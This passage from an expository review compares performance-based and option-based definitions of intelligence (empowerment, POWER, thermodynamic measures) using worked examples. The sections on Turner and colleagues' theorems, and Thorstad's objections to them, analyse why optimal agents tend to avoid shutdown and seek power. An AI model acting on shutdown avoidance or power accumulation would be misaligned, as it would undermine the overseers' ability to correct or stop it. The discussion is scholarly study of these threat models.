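Here a_t is the agent's action in state s_t, and s\* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The outer average is over the states the agent visits. The measure is the information realised under the agent's own policy, not the maximum its name suggests, and it is computed for one action at a time instead of a sequence.

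Counting how often each action leads to each state does not work well with text, because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, therefore uses a pretrained language model to convert observations and actions into lists of numbers. It then learns to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other runs, once from the present observation alone and once with the action included. The difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds. For example, if knowing the action raises the probability of the later observation from 1/8 to 1/2, the action adds 2 bits. The estimate can be biased and even negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

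They first checked EELMA on two text games small enough for direct calculation: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. When they varied the wording of the observations, direct counting had typical errors of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

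They then varied the agents while keeping each game the same, so the maximum empowerment could not explain the differences. Removing the instructions to reason in writing before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three earlier steps instead of none raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models had higher effective empowerment than smaller ones, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models showed no such pattern. Across these comparisons, effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward. As the games became harder, agents achieved a smaller share of the maximum empowerment and earned less reward.

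Song and colleagues ran their more realistic tests on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents call software tools. On WebArena, they compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all far behind the best models of late 2026. On τ-bench, they compared three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Setting | Relation between effective empowerment and discounted reward |
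|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: Shopping | No clear relation |
| WebArena: all four sites together | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Smaller models had higher empowerment |
| τ-bench: both together | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

Simpler measures were worse indicators of reward. For example, the variety of states an agent visited correlated with reward at 0.16 on WebArena and −0.71 on τ-bench. This is evidence that effective empowerment captures some control as well as variety. But the comparison covered only four models on each WebArena site, and the pooled τ-bench figure is based on six points.

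The failures had different causes. Song and colleagues suggest that the Shopping tasks depended on reasoning about prices, so reaching the right page was not enough. On Reddit, Qwen's empowerment was high relative to its poor results because 40% of its runs went to real external websites. In the retail test, all the models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks. The smaller models came close to the strong fool, because they invented many invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back, so their actions carried a lot of information about useless outcomes.

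The much weaker correlation across all four WebArena sites together suggests that the score still partly measures the situation. GPT-4o's effective empowerment was 0.71 bits on Reddit and 0.46 on Shopping Admin, although it earned more reward on Shopping Admin. The correlation also depends on the choice of reward. The strong correlations use discounted reward, which penalises o3 for taking more steps. Although o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o, 99 against 92 out of 655, its effective empowerment was lower on every site.

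The method also depends on goals more than its formula suggests. EELMA does not take the goals as input, but the researchers gave the agents many different ones to produce varied behaviour. An expert's actions then vary with goals that the state description omits, just as the expert's move in the hall carries 3 bits if the tester leaves out the card. If every run had the same goal, a perfectly predictable expert would score 0. The choice of prompts therefore partly determines the score, as the choice of tasks does in an ordinary test.

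Effective empowerment may be more useful for spotting important moments than for ranking agents. In a modified Shopping Admin site, agents had to find a username and password before they could work. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although logging in earned no reward. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to monitor agents that gain access to restricted systems.

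### Making rare but valid outcomes likely

Two physical proposals from 2026 measure how an agent changes the future compared with what would have happened without it. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the proportional increase in the probability of outcomes that are rare but valid:

I = (P(V) − δ)/δ.

V is a set of valid outcomes, δ is the small probability of V under passive dynamics, and P(V) is the probability of V when the agent acts. If δ is one in a thousand and the agent brings about an outcome in V half the time, I is 499.

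The standard of validity prevents random behaviour from scoring highly, but someone has to supply it. Suppose that a passive object in the hall would drift into each of the nine places with equal probability, and that only reaching the prize is valid. Then δ is 1/9 and the expert scores 8. The fool scores 0, as does the genius if it drifts. The hoarder scores −1 because it resists the drift and so never reaches the prize. If instead only staying in the hall is valid, the hoarder scores 8 and the expert scores −1.

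Chattopadhyay says that a user must also specify the passive baseline, the level of description and how finely to distinguish outcomes. These choices strongly affect the score. For example, an agent that always succeeds scores 999 if its target has a passive probability of one in a thousand, and 999,999 if that probability is one in a million.

The paper scores very different systems on one scale. Passive matter scores 0 and simple controllers score between 1 and 99. At writing sentences, GPT-5 scores about 6 × 10¹³ and an expert human about 5 × 10¹⁴. An ideal Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed, can exceed 10³⁰⁰⁰. The human score is based on an estimate that about 10⁷ of 5 × 10²¹ meaningful English sentences are exemplary, so one picked at random has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ probability of being exemplary. Chattopadhyay assumes that an expert trying to write an exemplary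 sentence succeeds almost every time.

GPT-5's score comes from the predictability of its text, not from ratings of its sentences. Its prose had an entropy of 0.74 bits per character, compared with 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg. Over 100 characters the difference is 3 bits, so Chattopadhyay divides the human score by 2³ = 8. This is a rough estimate, and the method gives impossible results if GPT-5's entropy is higher than that of the books. At 0.80 bits per character, its probability of writing an exemplary sentence would be 8. The comparison is therefore not good evidence about whether GPT-5 or a human expert is more intelligent.

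The formula itself is also flawed. A machine that prints the same exemplary sentence over and over would score as well as the human expert, because it always produces a rare valid outcome. Testing the machine on many different tasks would reveal its limits, but the tester would then have to choose and weight the tasks.

Chattopadhyay accounts for the paralysed genius by separating realised intelligence, the increase an agent actually produces, from potential intelligence, the largest increase available in its internal simulation of the world. The genius may have high potential intelligence but no realised intelligence. Chattopadhyay also proves that strength alone cannot produce high potential intelligence if the simulated agent makes valid outcomes more likely only when it has identified them. If it can multiply their probability by at most α and has identified a share Φ of them, its potential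 intelligence is at most (α − 1)Φ. With α = 1,000 and Φ = 0.01, the limit is about 10. But the definition does not require the simulation to match the real world, so an agent that wrongly imagines it has great powers could also score highly.

### Work per unit of irreversible information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, divides an agent's physical effect on the world by the information it irreversibly processes:

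χ = W_causal / I_irr.

The denominator, I_irr, counts distinctions that the agent's processing destroys, as when a computer erases a memory. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. If the agent destroys no distinctions, I_irr is 0 and χ is undefined.

The numerator is the work the agent puts into its environment, minus any increase it causes in the environment's stored capacity for work. Fagan measures that increase against a baseline in which the agent's boundary is passive, so the agent gets full credit for whatever it sets off but none for events that would have happened anyway. Someone who burns down a woodpile with one match gets credit for all the energy released, perhaps 100 million joules. Someone who uses 100 joules to charge a battery that keeps 90 gets credit for only 10.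 The strong fool can therefore score extremely well by starting a fire, while an agent that stores energy for later scores badly. The paralysed genius does no work on its environment, so it scores 0 however well it thinks.

Fagan's second version, χ_goal, counts only work that serves a goal. This rules out the fire unless burning the woodpile is the goal, but someone outside the theory has to supply the goal. The score also depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins. Fagan proposes drawing the smallest boundary that maximises χ and a companion measure of efficiency, so what counts as the agent depends partly on the score it would get.

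In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that Fagan measures outward effects, which can be large even when a system is brittle, short-sighted or self-destructive. Djordjevic would instead count the information in a system's internal state about the parts of the world that matter for its survival or goals. This gives the paralysed genius credit for what it knows. In a worked example, one agent learns a rule that keeps it safe, another memorises every case including an irrelevant detail, and a third memorises only the detail. The first two each hold 1 bit of useful information and the third holds none.

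Useful information alone does not distinguish the agent that learned the rule from the one that memorised every case. Djordjevic therefore adds "adaptive reach", the average probability of success over a chosen distribution of environments. When the number of irrelevant details varies, the agent that learned the rule scores 1.00 and the one that memorised the cases scores 0.54. Adaptive reach is a performance definition that uses probability of success instead of total reward. Djordjevic acknowledges that physics alone cannot determine what counts as success, so the user has to choose that as well as the environments.

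## What has been proved about how the two kinds of measure relate

The options open to an agent can determine how well the best possible agent would do when nobody yet knows the goal, though they do not show how well a particular agent acts. Suppose an agent on the five-by-five grid has two steps left. Someone draws one of the 25 cells at random and announces it, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it ends there. The agent can reach 13 cells from the centre and 6 from a corner, so its best chance of earning the reward is 13/25 = 0.52 from the centre and 6/25 = 0.24 from a corner.

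The agent's empowerment, E, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. Its best expected reward is therefore 2^E/25, so both measures rank all 25 cells in the same order.

Small changes to the task can break the match. If the agent learns the target eight steps ahead instead of two, it can reach the target from anywhere, so its early position no longer affects whether it succeeds. If the target is always one of the six cells within two steps of the south-west corner, the ranking reverses. An agent in that corner always succeeds, while an agent in the centre succeeds half the time.

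Chance can also reverse the ranking, even when all targets are equally likely. The sticking door described earlier opens half the time when the agent pushes and stays closed when it waits. An agent that is told "open" or "closed" with equal probability succeeds 75% of the time, and its empowerment is 0.32 bits. With a second door that produces the intended result 80% of the time for either action, and the opposite result otherwise, the agent succeeds more often, at 80%, but its empowerment is only 0.28 bits. Mutual information gives extra weight to results that identify the action with certainty. If the sticking door is open, the agent must have pushed, but neither result at the second door makes the action certain.

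### POWER, an average over reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend the idea from target cells to rewards in general. They use Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and V\*(s) is the highest discounted total that any policy can expect from state s. Their measure, POWER, averages over a probability distribution of reward functions:

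POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can choose freely between two states and stay in either, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With k states to choose from, the POWER is k/(k + 1), the average of the largest of the k rewards.

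On the grid, when γ is close to 0, only the reward in the agent's next cell matters. The agent has five cells to choose from in the centre and three in a corner, so its POWER is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in the centre and 3/4 = 0.75 in the corner. When γ is close to 1, POWER is 25/26 ≈ 0.96 everywhere, because the agent can walk to the best cell and stay there. Empowerment is also the same in every cell when the horizon is long. For values of γ in between, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For neighbouring cells with γ = 0.95, the difference is at most 0.05.

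POWER can differ between environments where empowerment, in its original form, is the same. Suppose an agent in each of two buildings walks through one of two halls and then enters one of two rooms. In the first building each hall leads to a different room, and in the second both halls lead to both rooms. One-step and two-step empowerment are 1 bit in either building. But if halls and rooms have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the highest total the agent can collect averages 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second, where it can choose the better hall and the better room separately. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, and acknowledge that empowerment could also reflect the difference if it counted whole paths instead of end points.

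POWER assumes optimal behaviour, so it has the same limitation as empowerment for rating agents. Turner and colleagues also define a version that uses the policy an agent would follow for each reward function. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but two of them can each be reached only by one exact action out of 10^(10^10). With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2, one that knows how to reach the three easy states averages 3/4, and one that knows the whole world averages 5/6.

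This version is a small-scale performance definition that averages an agent's value over many environments that differ only in their rewards. Replacing the agent's policy with the best policy for each reward function turns the average into a measure of the agent's situation. One important difference from universal intelligence is that the agent here knows the reward function from the start, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents have to discover what earns rewards.

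### When keeping options is best for most rewards

Turner and colleagues use POWER to support the claim that optimal policies tend to keep options open. In their main example, an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and can never go back. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place or switch between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one place and must leave the other as soon as it arrives.

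Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it also has an extra possibility. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right. So among all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favour the right as the left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense.

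Turner and colleagues' general theorem applies to two actions if the possible futures after one include a relabelled copy of the possible futures after the other, and if the agent cannot reach either set of states by starting with a different action. They admit that these conditions are hard to satisfy. The open grid, for example, does not satisfy them because an agent can reach any cell whichever way it first moves.

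A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the states or cycles of states in which they can remain forever matter, and most reward functions favour the larger of two similar sets of these. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately gets one final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, therefore make it best not to die immediately.

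"Most" reward functions can mean only half of them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise the share that favour avoiding shutdown in the two-room example to at least three quarters. The agent can stay forever in four states (shutdown, one place on the left and two on the right), and shuffling the rewards puts the highest of the four on shutdown only a quarter of the time. They suggest that in Pac-Man the share of reward functions that favour immediate death might be as low as one in a million.

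Acting optimally can differ from seeking POWER, so it is not true by definition that optimal agents prefer more options. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north, where it can reach three final destinations, or north-east, where it can reach only two of them. If rewards are random and the agent is far-sighted, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east. But going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour unless the best destination is the one available only from there.

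### Objections to counting reward functions

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems show little about how real agents will behave. In one objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, each representing something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would value the states in Dreamland similarly because they are much alike, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown depended on that number. Measures of empowerment have the same problem, because they depend on which differences the sensor records.

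Thorstad's other main objection is that the shuffled rewards are not the rewards the agent actually has. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her is not more likely to commit a crime just because many crimes are possible, even though each possible crime adds to the number of shuffles that favour crime. Training and experience shape an agent's goals and do not assign values to outcomes at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

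These objections are strongest against using the theorems to predict that advanced AI will take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they have not proved this about superintelligent AI. Thorstad points out that an agent in a better position to achieve its goals might use it to save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

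The objections matter less for comparing definitions of intelligence, because a measure of general ability is supposed to cover goals that an agent does not have. But the theorems still do not show that an agent with high universal intelligence tends to keep its options open. They give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, while universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Shuffling the rewards can turn a short program into a long one, and on some reference machines, an environment that rewards shutdown has a very short program.

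### Why no single ranking suits all goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much we can predict from an agent's options without assumptions about rewards at each step. In its model, agents make a series of choices and care only about the final outcome. Each available strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent's utilities for the outcomes come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike. The process rules out no pattern of utilities, except that the agent almost never values every outcome equally.

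If action A makes available every lottery that action B does, and others too, such an agent is more likely to choose A. If A also allows small improvements on B's lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1. A might allow these improvements by providing a general-purpose resource that helps with any goal. If A's lotteries include B's only after the outcomes are relabeled, it follows only that the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.

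Most real choices fall outside these cases, because each option removes a possibility that another keeps. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations can predict these agents' choices in every case. The proof compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one outcome more likely. The table shows this comparison for four outcomes, where each good outcome has a utility of 1 and each bad one 0.

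| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four outcomes | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Expected utility if three outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is good | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the ability to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the ability to favour the one good outcome. Empowerment assigns a number to every situation, so it ranks one ability above the other regardless of the agent. Here that ranking is right for the agent that is easy to please and wrong for the other. POWER avoids the problem only because its user must first choose a distribution of reward functions, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

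The two kinds of measure agree when an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. The agent then has the highest possible empowerment, and no other situation offers it a higher expected utility, whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent's options therefore predict its behaviour better when it has a realistic chance of near-total control than when every choice involves trade-offs.

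### From attaining goals to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig proved a more direct link in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a person with one of N possible goals and a robot assistant that does not know which. For any state and any way of behaving, they prove that

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ empowerment.

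The lower bound starts from the chance C(g) that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. Individual power, a measure that Heitzig developed with Ram Potham, combines these chances as log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where a larger exponent ζ gives more credit for reliable success. With ζ = 1 and no discounting, individual power is the logarithm of N times the average chance of success, where N is the number of goals. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the world's path, or how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching that path. Directed information sums, over all steps, how much the actions so far add to what the earlier states reveal about the next state. The empowerment at the end of the chain is the version with feedback, measured over whole paths.

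The late-announced target illustrates the four quantities. Suppose only the agent in the centre of the grid hears the announcement. It always takes the same route to a given cell, and stays put if the target is out of reach.

| Quantity | Value in the centre (bits) |
|---|---|
| Floor from goal attainment | 1.44 |
| Goal revelation | 2.72 |
| Realised directed information | 2.72 |
| Empowerment over whole paths | 4.64 |

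Twelve of the 25 targets each produce a unique path, which gives an observer the full log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits about the target. The other 13 (the centre and the 12 unreachable cells) all make the agent stay put, which gives only log₂(25/13) ≈ 0.94 bits. Goal revelation is the average over all 25 targets, 2.72 bits. Empowerment is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits because this version counts the agent's 25 two-step paths.

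The proof of the lower bound uses an observer who guesses that the target is the cell where the agent ends up. This guess is right whenever the agent succeeds, which is 52% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the observer can still be. Finding out whether the guess was right takes at most 1.00 bit on average. If it was wrong, which happens 48% of the time, finding out which of the other 24 cells was the target takes at most 4.58 more bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1.00 + 0.48 × 4.58 ≈ 3.20 bits. The observer started with 4.64 bits of uncertainty, so they must have learned at least 1.44 bits. The bound rises with the average chance of success, and it equals the full uncertainty about the goal if success is certain for every goal.

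The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions. The usual theorem about information passing along a chain does not apply, because actions also respond to what happens in the world, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a 1990 result by James Massey about channels with feedback. The gap between directed information and goal revelation is the influence of any randomness in the agent's behaviour that its goal does not explain. This gap is zero in the grid example because the agent doesn't act at random. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the agent's actual behaviour.

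The floor applies only when no path satisfies two goals at once, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another bound for goals that overlap. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a path would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by accident. For example, if people attain their goal 90% of the time and the average path satisfies two of eight possible goals, the accidental rate is 25% and goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. A company could estimate both rates from records that show what each person using an AI system wanted and whether they got it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using this bound to monitor how much power users retain, but not as a training reward, because rewarding a system for its score would make the measurement unreliable.

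### The toggle board and the scrambled interface

The chain guarantees nothing in the other direction. In one counterexample, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. The robot can make either the doors or a board of seven switches respond to the person.

If the board responds, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step. Over three steps, this gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the doors stay shut, so the person cannot attain any of the four goals, and an observer learns nothing about which one they are pursuing. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. The person can then attain whichever goal they have with certainty, and an observer learns the full 2 bits about which room they wanted.

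A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board by a margin of 5.30 bits, and adding switches or steps can increase that margin without limit. This problem did not arise with the late-announced target because every cell the agent could reach was a possible goal. Empowerment can predict expected performance very poorly when most of what an agent can control is irrelevant to every goal.

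In the other counterexample, a person has two possible goals. Pursuing either one succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same for both. An observer therefore learns the goal 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal brings about the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring can identify the goal just as well, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

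Swapping the controls doesn't change empowerment either, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of using them. A person who noticed the swap could succeed 90% of the time again by using the opposite control. The swap leaves the same possibilities open and changes only how well the person's behaviour fits the world. The resulting failure lowers a performance measure, but it can't affect any measure that stays the same when the goals' labels are exchanged.

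### Agreement in 50,000 random states

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how closely the measures agree in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, each of which can lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome can be the person's goal, and they always take the action most likely to achieve it.

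The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the proof guarantees. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from chance in the outcomes. Only 0.138 bits came from different goals leading to the same action, which happened in about a third of the states.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation within an environment | Same best state |
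|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not reported |

The last row is the most relevant to the two families of definitions. In this experiment the floor rises with the average chance of attaining a goal, so it ranks states in the same order as expected performance. A rank correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and expected performance order about 79% of pairs of states the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. This agreement is substantial, but far too weak to use one measure in place of the other.

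The conditions also favoured agreement between the two measures, since there were no useless switches or scrambled controls. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

### Whether AIXI maximises empowerment

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi make the much stronger claim that AIXI maximises empowerment as well as expected reward. If they were right, the agent that scores highest on the performance measures would also be the ideal agent according to the option measures.

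Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, the variant that learns to predict its own actions. They derive the equation

variational empowerment = I − D.

I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting history. D is a divergence that measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the optimal policy, and it is zero only when the two match. As Self-AIXI learns, D approaches zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

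The conclusion does not follow, because reducing D does not increase I. Variational empowerment is an estimate of the mutual information I that can never exceed it, and D is the amount by which the estimate falls short. If I is 0.20 bits and D is 0.15, the estimate is 0.05 bits. When D falls to zero, the estimate rises to 0.20 bits, but I is unchanged and the agent has no more influence than before. No step in the argument shows that the agent would move to a state where I is 3 bits.

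The derivation also equates two different kinds of prediction. The usual variational methods infer an action from its result, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its next action from what happened before it. An agent can become very good at predicting its own actions even if they have no effect. For example, someone who always presses the same button can predict the next press perfectly, even if the button does nothing.

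A further difficulty is that AIXI's next action is certain given its history, unless there are ties, so that action cannot share any information with its result. Over several steps, AIXI's actions can vary with what it observes. If it copies the results of coin tosses, for instance, its actions share information with the history, but that information flows from the coins to the agent. The directed information from its actions to later states is still zero, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove for any deterministic agent with a known goal. Hayashi and Takahashi note that when the optimal policy is deterministic, the divergence term can drop out of Self-AIXI's choice of action, leaving the ordinary rule of maximising expected reward.

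One possible reply is that *I* should be the maximum over all ways of acting, as in the paper's initial definition of empowerment. But *I* would then depend only on the situation, not on how well the agent predicts itself. Proving that AIXI maximises empowerment in this sense would require showing that it moves to the states with the most options.

AIXI does not always keep its options open. In the hall with eight doors, an AIXI that has learned to read the card goes straight to the room with the prize, and its empowerment drops from 3.17 bits to zero. If the card were going to arrive one step later, and waiting did not reduce its reward, AIXI would stay in the hall until the card came, because picking a door at random would win the prize only one time in eight.

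## Comparing the two kinds of definition as measures of intelligence

An agent can rank first under one kind of definition and near the bottom under the other. Suppose an agent starts at the centre of the five-by-five grid and is shown one of the 25 cells, picked at random. It earns a reward of 1 if it is standing on that cell after four steps. Four steps are enough to reach any cell from the centre, and an agent that arrives early can wait.

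The seeker walks to the target. The wanderer takes a random one of the five actions at each step. The corner-goer always walks to the south-west corner, and the sitter never moves. Under a performance definition, each agent's score is its average reward. Under an option definition, the score can be the two-step empowerment of the cell where the agent ends up.

| Agent | Average reward, random target | Reward if the target is always the centre | Final empowerment, random target (bits) | Same, with a sensor for one corner (bits) |
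|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.24 |
| Wanderer | 0.04 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 0.20 |
| Corner-goer | 0.04 | 0 | 2.58 | 1 |
| Sitter | 0.04 | 1 | 3.70 | 0 |

With a random target, the three agents that ignore it all earn 1/25 on average, because the target has a 1 in 25 chance of being where they stop. Only an agent whose movements depend on the target can do better. Final empowerment, however, depends only on where an agent stops. The seeker finishes on every cell equally often, and 16 of the 25 cells are against a wall, so it averages 3.16 bits. The sitter stays at the centre, where empowerment is 3.70 bits. Even the wanderer averages more than the seeker, because it finishes among the nine inner cells 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the seeker.

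A tester can change the performance ranking by reweighting the targets, and the empowerment ranking by changing the agent's sensor. If all the weight goes to the central target, the sitter and the seeker both get perfect performance scores, as would a stone in the sitter's place. If the sensor registers only whether the agent is in the south-west corner, the corner-goer has the most empowerment and the sitter has none.

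However, the performance score is less fragile than the empowerment score. The seeker earns 1 for every target, so no weighting of the 25 targets can put another agent above it, whereas switching sensors changes which cell has the highest empowerment. But the seeker's advantage depends on the tester using only environments that reward reaching the target. In an environment that rewarded avoiding the target, the seeker would earn nothing, and a reference machine that favoured such environments would reverse the ranking.

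### Legg and Hutter's criteria

Legg and Hutter listed twelve properties that a test or definition of intelligence should have. They used the list to compare universal intelligence with ten other proposals, none of which was an option measure, and admitted that some of their ratings were debatable. Seven of the properties show the main differences between universal intelligence and empowerment.

| Criterion | Universal intelligence | Empowerment |
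|---|---|---|
| Valid (captures intelligence itself) | Follows a widely used informal definition | Measures available control, not how well an agent uses it |
| Informative (gives an absolute number) | Yes, between 0 and 1 | Yes, in bits, but the number describes a situation |
| Wide range | From random behaviour to AIXI | From no control to total control, where all positions tie |
| General (applies to any system) | Any agent that can receive rewards | Any system with an actuator and a sensor |
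| Unbiased | Depends on the reference machine | Depends on the sensor and the horizon |
| Fully defined | Yes, given a reference machine | Yes, given the actions, sensor, horizon and starting state |
| Practical | Uncomputable, but sampling can approximate it | Computable in small worlds, costly with long horizons |

Validity matters most, and universal intelligence has the better case for it. Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists, extracted what they had in common and turned this into a formula step by step. But they picked those ten because the definitions took "a similar perspective", so the formula captures one mainstream idea of intelligence. Someone who identifies intelligence with abstract thought or the possession of knowledge has less reason to accept it.

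No comparable argument supports empowerment as a measure of intelligence. The researchers who proposed empowerment started from what helps organisms survive, but survival is a poor guide to intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Both measures are general, but in different ways. Legg and Hutter argue that no well-defined measure could cover more tasks than theirs. A broader one would have to test agents on a problem that no computer could pose, which would contradict the Church-Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure. Empowerment covers one situation at a time, but it applies to systems without a reward channel. A tester could calculate it for a bacterium without choosing a goal for the bacterium.

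That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the user of an option measure has to make other choices instead.

| Choice | Performance definition | Option definition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Rewards in each environment | None |
| What to include | A class of environments | A description of the state, and a sensor |
| How to weight it | A reference machine or a list of weights | None for empowerment; a source of randomness for path entropy |
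| How far to look ahead | A discount or a limit on total reward | A horizon |
| How to score an agent | None, since the score is already for a policy | A rule that turns scores for situations into one for the agent |

The choice of sensor partly determines what the agent pursues, as rewards do in performance-based definitions. In the game Crafter, for example, the choice of what to measure steered the agent towards gathering materials. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* acknowledges this kind of dependence, describing its scores, including empowerment per joule, as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". It also treats recognition and control as separate axes instead of adding them up.

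*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) raises a practical objection to performance-based definitions. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity but supply no concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. The paper offers such a family, consisting of small worlds that combine several rules. The tester sets the difficulty by choosing how many and which rules to withhold. The resulting measure is practical and fully defined, but it loses most of the generality of Legg and Hutter's. The paper describes even the hardest of its four levels as only a small step towards broad generalisation.

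### Whether intelligence needs a goal

The two families differ most in what they count as success. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". The grid partly supports them. If nobody ever announced a target, nothing in the seeker's behaviour would reveal its ability to read one and plan a route to it.

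However, this argument concerns how intelligence shows itself rather than what it is. An agent can have an ability it never shows, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Universal intelligence likewise averages over how the agent would perform in environments it will never meet. A tester needs goals to measure the ability, but that does not mean the agent must have a goal of its own.

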